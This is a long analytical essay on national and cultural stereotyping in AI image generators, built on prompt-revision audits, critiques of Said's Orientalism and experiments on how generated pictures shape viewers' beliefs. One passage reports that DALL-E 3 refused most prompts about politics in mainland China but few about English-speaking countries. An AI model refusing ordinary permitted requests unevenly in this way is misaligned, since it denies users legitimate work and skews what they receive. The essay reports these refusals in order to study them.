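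Researchers sent prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the rewritten versions. DALL-E 3 rewrote "a person doing sports in Egypt" to describe a runner in light fitness clothes beside the Nile, with the pyramids in the background. The clothes suit the activity, so an audit that looked only at clothing would find nothing wrong. For "an opposition politician in Australia", it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

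The markedness score measures how much naming a place changes the rewritten prompt. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two rewritten prompts, such as those for "a living room" and "a living room in Italy". The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, and Britain had the second lowest. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts were nearly as high.

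A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. The low American score does suggest that the systems treat American settings as the norm. Language might explain part of this, because the prompts that named no place were in English too. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Germany came third, ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts were also in English.

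### A flattening score worked through

The flattening score asks whether the rewriting adds the same few words whatever the subject. It averages two shares:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Urman and colleagues listed the words that each system added to prompts for each context and looked for distinctive ones, which the system added often for that context and rarely for others. Prevalence is the share of added words, counting each word once, that score in the top quarter for distinctiveness. Spread is the share of rewritten prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words.

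For Switzerland in French, DALL-E 3's ten words were "alps", "chalet", "alpine", "snow", "chocolate", "lake", "meadow", "valley", "snowy" and "winter". Suppose 18 per cent of all the different words it added were distinctive, and at least one of these ten appeared in 252 of the 280 rewritten prompts. These two figures are invented but fall within the ranges reported for Swiss and Nordic contexts. Prevalence is then 0.18 and spread is 252 / 280 = 0.90. The flattening score is their average, (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

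The real scores for Switzerland were above 0.48 in every system and language. Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5 with prompts in Swedish. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

The ranking depends partly on how the two shares are combined. Urman and colleagues write that they chose the ordinary average to penalise lopsided scores, but it doesn't do that, whereas a geometric mean (the square root of the two shares multiplied together) would. The Swiss example is flatter than an invented country with a prevalence of 0.40 and a spread of 0.60 by the ordinary average (0.54 against 0.50), but less flat by the geometric mean (0.40 against 0.49). Swiss and Finnish scores are lopsided because their contexts have few distinctive words, but those words turn up almost everywhere. The finding that snow and chalets appear in prompts about nearly everything is secure, but the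 two countries' place at the top of the ranking is less certain.

The score also doesn't separate stereotypes from ordinary details, so the researchers read the distinctive words themselves. "Pyramid" came first for Egypt in all three systems. "Sombrero" was among the top ten for Mexico in DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, while GPT-Image-1.5's list featured "papel picado", a cut-paper festival bunting. But Imagen 4's second word for Egypt was "koshary", a cheap dish of rice, lentils and pasta that people in Cairo eat every day, so it is an accurate local detail in a prompt about lunch. A panel of Egyptians could have sorted the list more reliably than the researchers, who say they don't speak for the cultures they studied.

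In an earlier study of DALL-E 3, Alsudais found that the prompt rewriting added "traditional" to 88 per cent of prompts for a couple cooking and 1 per cent of prompts for a person working on a laptop. This may partly explain why traditional dress was much more common in the cooking pictures. The word appeared in 50 per cent of the rewritten prompts behind pictures with traditional dress and 17 per cent of the others. This is only an association, and the word sometimes describes the food.

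Refusals can also distort a set of pictures. DALL-E 3 refused 72 per cent of prompts about politics in mainland China, but fewer than 17 per cent of those about politics in English-speaking countries. If an auditor leaves out the refusals, the pictures of China will contain fewer politicians and proportionally more festivals, regardless of what the image model has learned. GPT-Image-1.5 refused fewer prompts and showed no large bias of this kind.

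### The same prompt with and without revision

An image model might have drawn a stereotype even if the revised prompt hadn't included it. Urman and colleagues tested this with SDXL Lightning (a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL) and Flux 2 Dev, two image models that have no revision step. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions, with all other settings the same. Another program described every picture in words, and the researchers calculated flattening from the descriptions.

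| Image model | Flattening with original prompts | Flattening with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Lightning | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Flux 2 Dev | 0.85 | 0.98 |

These figures aren't comparable with the scores for the rewritten text. Some of the values behind them exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so they seem to be sums. The increase is still meaningful because the researchers calculated both columns the same way.

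The individual words are easier to interpret. With Flux, "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in 12 per cent of the descriptions of British pictures made from original prompts and 40 per cent of those made from rewritten ones. "Desert" rose from 0 to 14 per cent for Australia. Britain had by far the largest increase in flattening with both models, 34 per cent with SDXL and 52 per cent with Flux. In an audit that compares Egypt with Britain, rewriting prompts could narrow the gap by filling British pictures with flags and red buses, without making the pictures of Egypt any better.

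India was a partial exception. Its flattening score was already high with the original prompts and rose by only 2 to 4 per cent, because the image models already drew bindis, dhotis and curry from those prompts. Revision added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli, patterns that people make on the ground at festivals. The word "unpaved" appeared in 7 per cent of the descriptions of SDXL's Indian pictures before revision and in none afterwards. Revision may therefore have made India look less poor and more festive.

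The main experiment covers only four English-speaking contexts (the United States, Britain, Australia and India) and one revision system. It doesn't test Egypt or Mexico, where the rewritten words looked most exotic. In a smaller test on Switzerland, revision changed the pictures even after accounting for the prompt's language, and added lederhosen and fondue. The researchers chose the language model that did the rewriting, a small one named GPT-5.4-nano, so the results may differ for someone who types a request into ChatGPT.

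Using the original prompts is the same as switching revision off, so it is the closest thing to a tested fix at any stage. Without revision, average flattening was about 13 per cent lower in both models. But revision also adds detail that users may want, so a more useful experiment would compare the current rewriting with an equally detailed version that avoids national props unless the user asks for them. Urman and colleagues leave open whether changing the revision step would be enough.

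### Captions for photographs of human zoos

Some image generators can also describe pictures. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) had Midjourney v6 caption 100 photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions that put colonised people on display. Nearly all the photographs date from the 1880s to the 1930s, and most come from Europe and the United States. The researchers collected more than 3,800 captions and used 2,000 of them to calculate how often five kinds of harm occurred.

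| Kind of harm | Share of captions | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | 54.5% | Wrong cultures, clothes described as rags, cheerful accounts of coercion |
| Essentialism | 41.6% | Broad labels such as "tribal" and "traditional" |
| Othering | 28.4% | People described as exotic, primitive or violent |
| Infantilisation | 26.8% | Adults described as children, or as happily playing |
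| Dehumanisation | 11.1% | People described as animals or objects |

The worst captions called people savages or apes, which is clearly harmful under any theory. The larger percentages are harder to interpret, because a caption could count as essentialism for calling clothes "traditional" and as erasure for calling them "jeans". The researchers also used no comparison photographs, so the figures can't show how Midjourney describes ordinary pictures of Africans, or pictures of Europeans from the same period. The original caption was visible in 17 of the photographs, and the software sometimes tried to read it, so some of the colonial language could have come from those original captions.

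*'We can see a savage'* tests how models describe images, not how they generate them. A model that calls a man in a photograph a savage might still draw a Congolese accountant at a desk. The captions would affect generation if a developer used them to train an image generator, but Alenichev and colleagues don't show that anyone has.

They also don't know how the language got into the system, and write that they "can only speculate". Some captions contained the code that Midjourney users type to set a picture's proportions, so the captioning software may have learned partly from users' prompts. In that case, some of the words could come from recent users rather than from colonial archives.

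### What an auditor can attribute to training data

Prompt revision can shape the pictures, though auditors often blame the training data for whatever they find in them. Auditors can rule out revision by giving the prompt directly to an open model. Stable Diffusion XL has no revision step of its own, so the persistent costumes that Ghosh and colleagues found in its pictures must have another source. The remaining possibilities are the photographs, the captions, the filter and the guidance setting.

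| What the auditor finds | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The sombrero is in the rewritten prompt, and is much rarer in pictures made from the original | Revision adds it | Whether the language model learned it from its own training text or followed an instruction to add local colour |
| The sombrero appears when an open model gets the original prompt | The image model adds it | Whether the photographs, captions, filter or settings are responsible |
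| The sombrero becomes rarer when the auditor lowers the guidance strength | The setting exaggerates it | Why the model linked it with Mexico in the first place |
| Sombreros are as common in the training pictures captioned "Mexico" as in the output | The captioned pictures are enough to explain it | Whether photographers, caption writers or the filter made them so common |

The last row requires access to the training pictures. LAION-5B is public, so researchers can make this comparison for early versions of Stable Diffusion. To show that the data caused the sombreros, they would also need to retrain the model on changed data and keep everything else the same.

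An auditor of a closed generator can compare the rewritten prompt with the picture only if the company discloses the prompt. Alsudais could not get rewritten prompts from Google's interface for Nano Banana Pro, and xAI stopped returning them around March 2026, before Urman and colleagues could test its system. If a company discloses neither the training data nor the rewritten prompts, an auditor who finds sombreros in 25 pictures out of 25 can attribute them to the system as a whole, but not to its training data.

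## Whether a critique of Western authors applies to models trained on the web

A sombrero in a generated picture has no single author. Photographers, caption writers, the people whose ratings trained a filter and the engineers who chose the settings may all have contributed to it. Said's *Orientalism* is about authors such as Flaubert, most of them British or French, whose travels, books and government posts he could describe. A critic who applies it to an image generator has to show that the argument still works for images with no single author.

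### What carries over

Much of Said's argument concerns repetition, and this part applies well to image generators. He studied how groups of texts "acquire mass, density, and referential power among themselves", as when Nerval copied Lane. Said also wrote that the real Orient at most provoked a writer to a vision and "very rarely guided it". This fits an image generator even better than it fits Nerval, who travelled in the region, because the model learns only from pictures and text. Whatever recurs in them becomes likely to appear in its images.

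Said's argument doesn't depend on bad intentions, so a model's lack of them is no defence. In the introduction to *Orientalism*, he had already applied it to television and film, complaining that they forced information into "more and more standardized molds". *Artificial intelligence reinvents Orientalism for the digital age*, an opinion piece in Daily Sabah, extends the argument to generative AI, arguing that the technology maintains control over how non-Western cultures are represented.

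Writers cited Lane because he was an authority, and so a few books came to dominate a field. Training, though, gives weight mainly to how often something appears in the data. If a collection holds one scan of *The Snake Charmer* and ten thousand holiday photographs of Marrakesh, the photographs will do far more to shape the model's images of Morocco. A model is therefore more likely to repeat popular imagery than the scholarship at the centre of Said's book.

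A repeated motif doesn't always come from a Western author. The best-known example of a pharaoh's headcloth is on the gold mask of Tutankhamun, which Egyptian craftsmen made for an Egyptian king. A model might have learned the motif from museum photographs of the mask, from Hollywood costumes or from souvenir stalls in Luxor.

### Said, Foucault and the missing author

Said borrowed the idea of discourse from Foucault but disagreed with him about authors. According to Said, Foucault thought that an individual text or author generally counts for very little. Said believed in the "determining imprint of individual writers", at least for Orientalism, and his method includes working out where each writer stands in relation to the Oriental material. His reading of Flaubert's night in Esna centers on the fact that Flaubert was foreign, male and comparatively rich. *Orientalism's Discourse* argues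 that Said's central thesis would lose much of its meaning and value without the concept of the individual.

A diffusion model has no standpoint in this sense, though the photographers behind its training images had many different ones. Even in the Sierra Leone sample from Flickr, locals took more than a quarter of the pictures. A large web collection will also include stock photographs, news pictures, museum catalogues and tourist-board advertisements. The model's default images mix all of these points of view, even if visitors' pictures dominate.

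Foucault's version of discourse therefore suits image generators better than Said's. It lets a critic describe patterns in the pictures without finding anyone who holds the corresponding opinions, but it also leaves nobody answerable for those patterns. Said had a practical reason to keep individual authors in his account, since he wanted scholars to behave differently. His last chapter praises several who had escaped the habits of their field by examining their own methods. An image model can't examine its own methods, but the people who choose its training pictures and write its instructions for prompt revision can examine theirs.

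### Companies in the role of the empire

Said also tied Orientalism to imperial rule. The companies that own image models seek customers and revenue in countries like Egypt, but they don't seek to govern them. His argument might still apply to the models if this commercial interest plays the role that imperial interest played in his account.

Kotliar's *Data orientalism* (2020) examines the people behind an algorithm, which few critics of AI images have done. The research ran from 2013 to 2018 and included 40 interviews in the Israeli data industry. One company, which Kotliar calls Extractive, profiled phone users for clients in China, Singapore and the Philippines. Users logged into an app through Facebook, and the software sorted them into 30 groups with English names such as "hipster", "globetrotter" and "sporty".

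Extractive's staff boasted that the software ignored language and culture because it classified people by their likes and shares, but in interviews they talked about little except culture. A vice-president described China as an outdated country with no computers, and the chief data scientist called East Asian phone users "uncomplicated" people who thought spam was fun. Kotliar argues that these opinions were part of the business plan, since the supposed backwardness of Asians made them look like an easy market. Yet the software itself didn't exoticise anyone, and it classified a Singaporean executive as a Western consumer type.

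This is a good reason not to infer developers' opinions from a model's pictures, or vice versa. The case also shows contempt without power over its target, which is rare in Said's examples. Extractive was a small start-up describing giant corporations, and Kotliar thinks it called them backward partly to feel Western itself. It did have power over the phone users, who unknowingly handed over their data.

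Extractive sold profiles, while Netflix distributes pictures. *Algorithmic orientalism*, by Araujo and de Albuquerque, argues that Netflix acts imperialistically in how it represents China to Brazilians, because it seeks monopoly control of internet television. AI image companies are in a somewhat similar position, since a few of them decide what a Brazilian user's picture of China looks like by default, and neither Brazilians nor Chinese people have much say in it.

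That matches the part of Said's charge about outsiders speaking for the people shown, but not the part about Balfour using British knowledge of Egypt to defend occupying it. In *Uneven development*, Halpern cautions against broad analogies between past empires and present platforms, and recommends following specific colonial formations and archives instead. For example, showing that digitised colonial postcards supplied a tenth of a model's training images of Algerian women would explain far more than calling an AI company the new East India Company.

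### A Western gaze or plain flattening

The exotic pictures might have a simpler cause. A model may reduce any place named in the prompt to its most distinctive features, regardless of who used to rule there. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Comparison | If the model repeats a Western gaze | If it only flattens |
|---|---|---|
| Formerly colonised places and equally unfamiliar others | The colonised places look more exotic | Both look about equally exotic |
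| Non-Western women and men | Women carry most of the exotic detail | Any gap matches real differences in dress |
| Egypt as drawn by an American and a Chinese model | The Chinese model's Egypt looks less exotic, or exotic in another way | Both models draw pyramids |
| The same request in English and in Arabic | The Arabic request gives more ordinary pictures | Both requests give the same props |
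| Western countries | The model spares them | It flattens them too |

Zhao and Liu's country figures allow a rough check of the first prediction, about colonial history, though their study wasn't designed to test it. India, Egypt, Brazil and South Korea, which were all once under foreign rule, averaged 3.88 cultural symbols per picture, while Japan, China and Russia averaged 4.21. Moving China into the first group, because foreign powers controlled parts of it, doesn't change the order. Seven countries are too few to prove much, but the difference is the opposite of what a Western gaze would lead us to expect. The most uniformly depicted nationalities in *ViSAGe* included Malawians and Djiboutians, whom European powers colonised, but also Bhutanese and Mongolians, whom they did not.

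Alsudais's pictures would allow a much better test, because they cover 206 nationalities. Anyone with access to them could compare Thailand with Myanmar, for example, or Nepal with Sri Lanka. The countries in each pair have much in common, but Britain ruled only the second.

The best evidence for a colonial pattern comes from images of Americans. When Ghosh and colleagues added "Indigenous" to their prompts, the people shown wore feathers instead of baseball caps. This difference matches the divide between settlers and the people they displaced, but it might also appear for any minority with a well-known costume. An auditor could test this by prompting for Amish Americans, who were not colonised, and checking whether straw hats are as hard to remove from the images as feathers.

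Said's reading of Flaubert and Nochlin's of Gérôme both suggest that a Western gaze would give women more of the exotic detail than men. Consistent with this, Zhao and Liu report 3.90 cultural symbols per picture for non-Western women, 2.52 for non-Western men and about 2.4 for Westerners of either sex.

The statistical evidence for this finding is weak. The study design produced 72 pictures of women and men, but the analysis treats them as more than 250 observations. The paper's summary table gives different averages for women, 3.67 and 2.54, and the gap in that table is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Real differences in dress could also explain part of the finding, since women in India and several other countries wear traditional clothes in public more often than men do.

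Ghosh and colleagues, Alsudais, and Zhao and Liu all tested systems from American or British companies. Dai and colleagues included China's Qwen-Image, but their results don't show whether it draws Chinese cooks in ordinary clothes. These studies therefore leave open whether models from China, India or the Gulf depict their own cultures differently.

A Chinese model's pictures of other countries could help show whether exoticism comes from a Western perspective or from distance. If the model draws Chinese cooks in aprons and Egyptian cooks in headcloths, then distance from home is enough to produce exoticism, and the West has no special part in it. Its pictures of China would be less informative, because both explanations predict that they would look more ordinary. Distance predicts this because a Chinese model has probably learned from more pictures of China, and more varied ones.

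A developer in Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi may train on the same English-captioned collections as Western developers, so a familiar-looking result could still have a Western source. Non-Western countries also have their own traditions of exoticizing other peoples. *Reverse orientalism* applies Said's thesis to Japan's long involvement in China, and argues that a stronger culture tends to use its picture of a weaker culture to justify reforming that culture. A Chinese model could plausibly show Han Chinese people as ordinary and Tibetans as picturesque.

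Prompting in a local language doesn't remove the stereotypical details. Urman and colleagues wrote their prompts about Egypt and Switzerland in languages used there, and prompt revision still added pyramids and chalets, so a user in Cairo may also get a tourist's view of Egypt.

A fair test of whether prompting in Arabic reduces stereotypes would be to send the same request about Egypt in Arabic and in English, with automatic prompt revision turned off, and count the headcloths in each set of images. Similar counts would be hard to interpret, because some systems may translate the prompt into English before generating an image. A large difference would be the clearest sign yet that a model has learned outsiders' view of Egypt from English captions and residents' view from Arabic ones.

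### Has Orientalism moved to English?

The last row of the table is the hardest to explain by a Western gaze. France and Germany scored like South Korea on Zhao and Liu's index, and Urman and colleagues found the most severe flattening in Switzerland and Finland. A defender of the Western gaze explanation could point out that British tourists visited the Alps for picturesque scenery throughout the nineteenth century, so rich outsiders helped create the image of Switzerland as a land of chalets and snow. That would justify the term "exoticism" but not "Orientalism", because Britain didn't rule Switzerland.

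Zhao and Liu describe Said's Orientalism as a system whose boundaries shift with power, and conclude that the boundary now separates the English-speaking core from everyone else. They attribute this to English dominating training data and AI companies being concentrated in English-speaking countries.

Zhao and Liu can't show a shift over time because they generated all their pictures in September and October 2025 and have no earlier ones in which France was on the other side of the line. They also sent English prompts to three systems, all from American companies, so they can't separate the effect of the language from that of the companies' location. One of the three, Nano Banana, is a closed Google model, but they describe it as an open-source model trained on more diverse data.

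The paper also divides countries in two different ways. It says the low scores of Japan and South Korea show that the pattern follows civilisation rather than wealth, but Germany scored slightly lower than South Korea. The results from Urman and colleagues complicate this further, since the three least flattened countries in their study were the United States, Germany and Romania. They measured words rather than pictures, which may explain some of the disagreement, but an explanation based on English can't account for Romania's result.

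A theory can have content even if its boundary moves. In Said's account, the centre of Orientalism moved from Britain and France to the United States after the Second World War. He tied the move to oil, trade and university funding, which anyone can check without looking at paintings. Zhao and Liu instead drew the boundary from the scores and then explained away Australia, which didn't fit, so no set of scores could refute a thesis used this way.

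Researchers could repair the critique by specifying, before they generate any images, which cultures they expect a model to treat as the norm. If the norm comes from the English language, Ireland, Canada and New Zealand should score close to Britain. If it comes from where the companies are based, a Chinese system given Chinese prompts should treat China as the norm. Gemini's images of Irish birthday parties included leprechaun hats, which seems to count against the language explanation.

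Urman and colleagues' results better support the narrower claim that prompt revision treats the United States and Britain as close to an unstated norm. This bias is worth correcting, but it is different from treating the rest of the world as the Orient.

### When the people depicted made the pictures

Said knew that Orientalist images didn't come only from outsiders. Near the end of *Orientalism*, he describes the paradox of an Arab who sees himself as the kind of "Arab" that Hollywood produces, and concludes that the modern Orient "participates in its own Orientalizing". If a model learned to depict Switzerland from Swiss advertisements, or Egypt from Egyptian ones, it is unclear whose view of the country its images reproduce.

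In Japan, even the customers for exotic images can be local. The Japan Times' *Shock of the new modernism as a cultural force* (2002) reports that the Japan Travel Bureau advertised trips to Kyoto as time travel, and that Japanese people commonly find their native culture exotic. A model that puts everyone in Kyoto in a kimono may therefore have learned this from pictures that Japanese photographers took for Japanese tourists. Nishijima's dissertation on tourism in Japan considers other audiences too. It finds that Orientalist images still shape what visitors look for, but also examines the growing number of visitors from Greater China and the legacy of Japan's own colonial rule.

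A gaze that seems Japanese may also be partly Western. In *Complicit exoticism*, the media scholar Koichi Iwabuchi (1994) argues that Western Orientalism and Japanese self-Orientalism depend on each other. Both present Japan as unified and utterly unlike the West, and they differ mainly on whether this is good. During the Second World War, the Japanese government promoted an image of a loyal, collective people, and the Allies reused it to portray the Japanese as an obedient mass. The historian Arif Dirlik made a related argument about China, that Asians had helped to produce Orientalism.

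Iwabuchi also shows that a national character can be recent. Around 1900, German observers complained that Japanese workers took holidays whenever they liked and wouldn't accept factory discipline. Diligence and loyalty became "Japanese" traits as schools and workplaces spread the values of the samurai, a class that had made up about 6 per cent of the population. This unified image of the Japanese left out the Ainu, Koreans and burakumin (a group descended from outcasts), who together made up about 4 per cent, and obscured differences between classes and between men and women.

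A photograph taken by a local person can still reflect an outsider's view, so knowing whom the picture was for helps more than knowing who took it. An auditor could compare a tourist board's foreign-language advertisements with its domestic ones, and both with ordinary family photographs. If only the foreign-language advertisements look exotic, local photographers are probably supplying what foreign viewers want. If the domestic ones look exotic too, as the Kyoto advertisements suggest, the outsider may be someone from elsewhere in the same country, such as an office worker from Tokyo.

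The model adds a distortion of its own by dropping the purpose of the images it learns from. An advertisement for Kyoto shows kimonos to sell a weekend away from ordinary life, and viewers know this. A model that learns from the advertisement may show the same kimono when someone asks for a Japanese person buying groceries, presenting it as part of ordinary life.

### Said's name and Said's argument

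Writers on AI use Said's vocabulary in very different ways. *The internet and the techno orientalism of the algorithms* (2021) uses "techno-Orientalism" for any search result that gives a stereotypical view of the Middle East or the developing world. This definition omits Said's argument, since it doesn't require anyone to gain from the result or to have authority over the people it describes. Daily Sabah's *Orientalism and Islamophobic artificial intelligence* calls such bias a continuation of Western epistemology, a claim so broad that it is unclear how to classify a biased Chinese model.

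An essay on the history website Bunk points out that Said objected to a system in which knowledge and power supported each other. A paper that counts stereotypes and cites Said has examined only the depictions, not that system.

Zhao and Liu do better than that by testing for a basic division between East and West, the second of Said's three meanings of Orientalism. But they attribute the division to "centuries of Orientalist visual production" in the training data without examining that data, so they rely on Said's conclusion instead of evidence.

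Even papers that don't draw on Said can describe their results in colonial terms that go beyond what they measured. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion and related the results to "colonial logics". In the older version, attractive faces resembled those with positive traits, such as intelligence, more than those with negative ones. The difference was 0.084 for Asian women and 0.013 for White women. This gap is compatible with a colonial explanation, but the only racial labels in the prompts were Asian, Black and White, so the comparison can't separate Indians, whom Britain ruled, from Japanese people, whose country had its own empire.

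Kotliar comes closest to using the whole argument, by asking who classified whom, what the classifiers said about those people and what they hoped to sell. A study of images could do the same with a single motif, such as the pharaoh's headcloth. Researchers could search LAION-5B for pictures of it and establish who took them, who wrote the captions and for which audience. They would then have to find out who uses the generated pictures and for what, which they cannot learn from training data.

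## Deciding which depictions count as harmful

Someone who calls the picture of the Egyptian cook in a pharaoh's headcloth harmful may mean that it wrongs Egyptians, that it distresses Egyptians who see it, or that it changes how other people think of or treat Egyptians. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a picture can wrong people who never see it and can upset people without changing what anyone else thinks.

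### Wronging people who never posed

If a newspaper added a pharaoh's headcloth to a photograph of a real cook in Cairo, it would clearly wrong her. When an image generator produces a Cairo cook in the same headcloth, the cook doesn't exist, so any victims must be the people who use the generator or Egyptians in general.

It is easier to argue that stereotyped images harm users. If an Indian company wants a picture of women in business suits and keeps getting sarees, the tool works worse for it than for a British company. Kiden and colleagues borrow a classification of harms in which this kind includes the extra work some people must do to get a usable result. The classification also covers harm between individuals, such as harassment, and harm to society, such as misinformation. The same image could be harmful in several of these ways, so a critic should say which one they mean.

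The argument is less direct for Egyptians in general, because Blum objected to stereotyping on the grounds that the person who does it fails to see someone as an individual, and a model doesn't see anyone. The objection therefore has to apply to the companies that sell the model and the people who publish its pictures. They offer a service that shows Britons in clothes suited to what they are doing, but chooses Egyptians' clothes according to where they come from. This seems unfair even if nobody in Egypt notices, just as a shop's secret rule against Egyptian customers would be unfair to Egyptians who never tried to go in.

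The unfairness may still be slight. A generator that gives every Frenchman a beret also treats the French unequally, but few people would call that a serious wrong. How serious it is depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether anyone has used the same image to oppress the group. Audits can establish that the unequal treatment exists, but whether a picture wrongs people is a moral question that no experiment can settle.

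### What upset the people depicted

The most direct evidence of distress comes from a study by Sourojit Ghosh, Nina Lutz and Aylin Caliskan, which Ghosh describes in *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations*. They interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users. Each looked at 50 pictures for each of two prompts that named their own gender or nationality, chose 20, and ranked them from most to least expected. The researchers recruited another 133 people online in late 2023 to do the ranking without an interview.

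The online rankings measure surprise, not distress. One picture of "a person" was among the most typical of the model's output, based on its average similarity to the other pictures. Of the 74 people who ranked it, 55 put it near the bottom.

The interviews come closer to showing distress. An Egyptian woman complained that Stable Diffusion "thinks of Egypt only in Pharaoh terms", but the pictures she called "pretty upsetting" were the sexualised ones that appeared for "woman from Egypt". She also asked why only certain prompts produced them.

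Software that rates pictures for sexual content only partly supports her complaint. On a scale from 0 to 1, pictures of Egyptian women averaged 0.28, higher than those of British women (0.16) but lower than those of American women (0.32). Venezuelan women had the highest average, at 0.77. Stable Diffusion had replaced some of the most explicit pictures with black squares, which may have lowered Egypt's score. The Egyptian, Mexican and Venezuelan women in the study were angry when they learned what the squares meant, and angrier when they learned that few other prompts produced them. Their anger therefore depended partly on how the model treated other people, which can't be judged from a single picture.

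An Indian man from a city accepted that most of the pictures of Indians would look rural, but expected one or two of the 50 to look like him. His expectation was modest, because 65 per cent of Indians live in the countryside, and a representative model would produce a set of 50 with no city people less than once in a billion times (0.65⁵⁰).

These interviews show that people object to such pictures and that some are angry about them. They can't show how common or lasting the distress is, because one or two people per country took part, and each was interviewed once. The interviews also concern Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old model.

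### What the pictures do to other people

The experiment closest to a test of exotic dress looked at beards and head coverings. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed Americans six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men. Some participants saw only bearded men, generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Others saw men with varied facial hair, generated by a version the researchers had retrained for variety. Both groups then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. A parallel experiment used pictures of women, with either all six or half of them in head coverings. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

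The uniform pictures raised people's estimates and the varied ones lowered them, compared with those of people who saw no pictures. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference, so an "AI-generated" label would probably not prevent the effect.

One reason for caution is that participants had to describe the facial hair or head covering in every picture just before giving their estimate, which drew attention to it. Another is that AlDahoul and colleagues count a higher estimate as more biased without comparing it with the real share. If most women in the region cover their hair, the uniform pictures may have moved some estimates closer to the truth. Estimating how many people have beards is also different from judging what bearded people are like.

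Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether AI-generated images change people's judgements about individuals. In an experiment with 100 participants, people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half, and chose again. White men made up 85 per cent of the generated managers. Participants chose a White man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

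Only the hiring experiment in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* comes close to measuring how people treat others. In it, 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer-support job. Some first saw applicants with AI-generated faces that other people had rated as very attractive. These participants then rated a later set of applicants, shown with photographs of real people, as less hireable and less trustworthy, and advanced fewer of them to interview. Retouched photographs of real people had no such effect.

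Some evidence comes from text instead of pictures. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes four experiments on first impressions of men and women, in which AI-written text could strengthen or reverse gender stereotypes. All the faces belonged to young White adults, so the results provide little evidence about nationality.

Generated pictures can therefore change what people believe about a group's appearance, whom they associate with a job, and how they rate applicants. Seeing many pictures of Egyptians in headcloths would plausibly make some viewers think of Egyptians as more old-fashioned or remote. But none of these experiments tested that, and all measured the effect soon after people saw the pictures.

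### When the stereotype is flattering

Exotic pictures are often attractive, which makes them seem harmless, and people may be less careful with stereotypes that seem harmless. In *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults on how people choose between generated pictures. The more stereotypical pictures people had to choose from, the more likely they were to pick one. Making them aware of the stereotypes could lead them to avoid those they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless. The experiments tested stereotypes about sex and race, but most people outside Egypt would probably consider a picture of a glamorous pharaoh harmless too.

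A flattering picture can do harm by setting a standard that real people don't meet. In the hiring experiment, the attractive generated faces hurt applicants who weren't in the pictures. Similarly, someone used to exotic pictures of splendid ancient Egyptians might find a real Egyptian accountant disappointing, or not very Egyptian. Praise can also serve a political purpose, as it did in Balfour's speech.

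The psychological part of this argument is still a guess, but a version of the hiring experiment could test it. One group of participants would see 25 pictures of Egyptians in headcloths, another would see 25 of Egyptians in everyday clothes, and both would then rate the same job applications from Egyptian engineers. If the headcloths made no difference to the ratings, a critic could still say that the pictures are unfair to Egyptians, but would have less reason to say that they make employers less likely to hire Egyptians.

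### Eight questions

A judge of generated pictures can ask these questions in order:

1. Did the user ask for the feature? If so, questions 3 to 5 don't apply, because the model was right to include it. A sombrero that prompt revision added doesn't count as the user's request.
2. Is the feature accurate? Someone who knows the place should check that the garment or object exists, belongs to the right region and period, and suits the occasion.
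3. Is it more frequent than its base rate? The base rate should describe the same kind of people in the same situation as the prompt.
4. Does it spread across unrelated prompts? The judge should change the activity and the setting, and then ask outright for something else.
5. Is the comparison group spared? The group may be another nationality, or other people in the same country.
6. Does it repeat a picture that people once used to rule or belittle the group? The judge should be able to name a speech, a book, an exhibition or an advertisement that used it.
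7. What do the people depicted say? The answer should include their disagreements.
8. Who will see the picture, and for what use?

Questions 2 to 5 establish whether the set distorts the group. Questions 6 to 8 help to decide whether the distortion is harmful. Question 6 is mainly about whether the picture wrongs people, question 7 about whether it distresses them, and question 8 about whether it is likely to affect how others think or act.

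A default depiction should count as harmful when the distortion is clear and at least one of the last three answers gives a specific reason for concern. This rule is better than adding up the answers, which would give a history of conquest the same weight as a hat that appears unusually often. Distortion without a specific reason for concern is still a fault that a developer should correct.

An accurate picture can also be harmful. The picture of a Dalit outside a temple shows a real practice, but it could teach a child that this is where Dalits belong. A user's request doesn't excuse every depiction either, since a user may ask for a racist caricature. So the last three questions apply even to accurate pictures and to features the user requested.

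### How many sarees are too many?

All the women wore sarees in four pictures of a middle-class Indian family used in focus groups by Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues. A critic who calls this over-representation needs to know what share of such women wear sarees in real life. A single figure would be hard to defend, because the share varies with age, region and occasion, and a family may dress up for a portrait. The table therefore assumes a range of 20 to 80 per cent, and treats each picture as showing one woman.

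| Assumed base rate | Over-representation if every picture shows a saree | Chance that an unbiased model gives 4 out of 4 | Chance that it gives 25 out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.2% | Almost none |
| 50% | 2 | 6% | Almost none |
| 80% | 1.25 | 41% | 0.4% |

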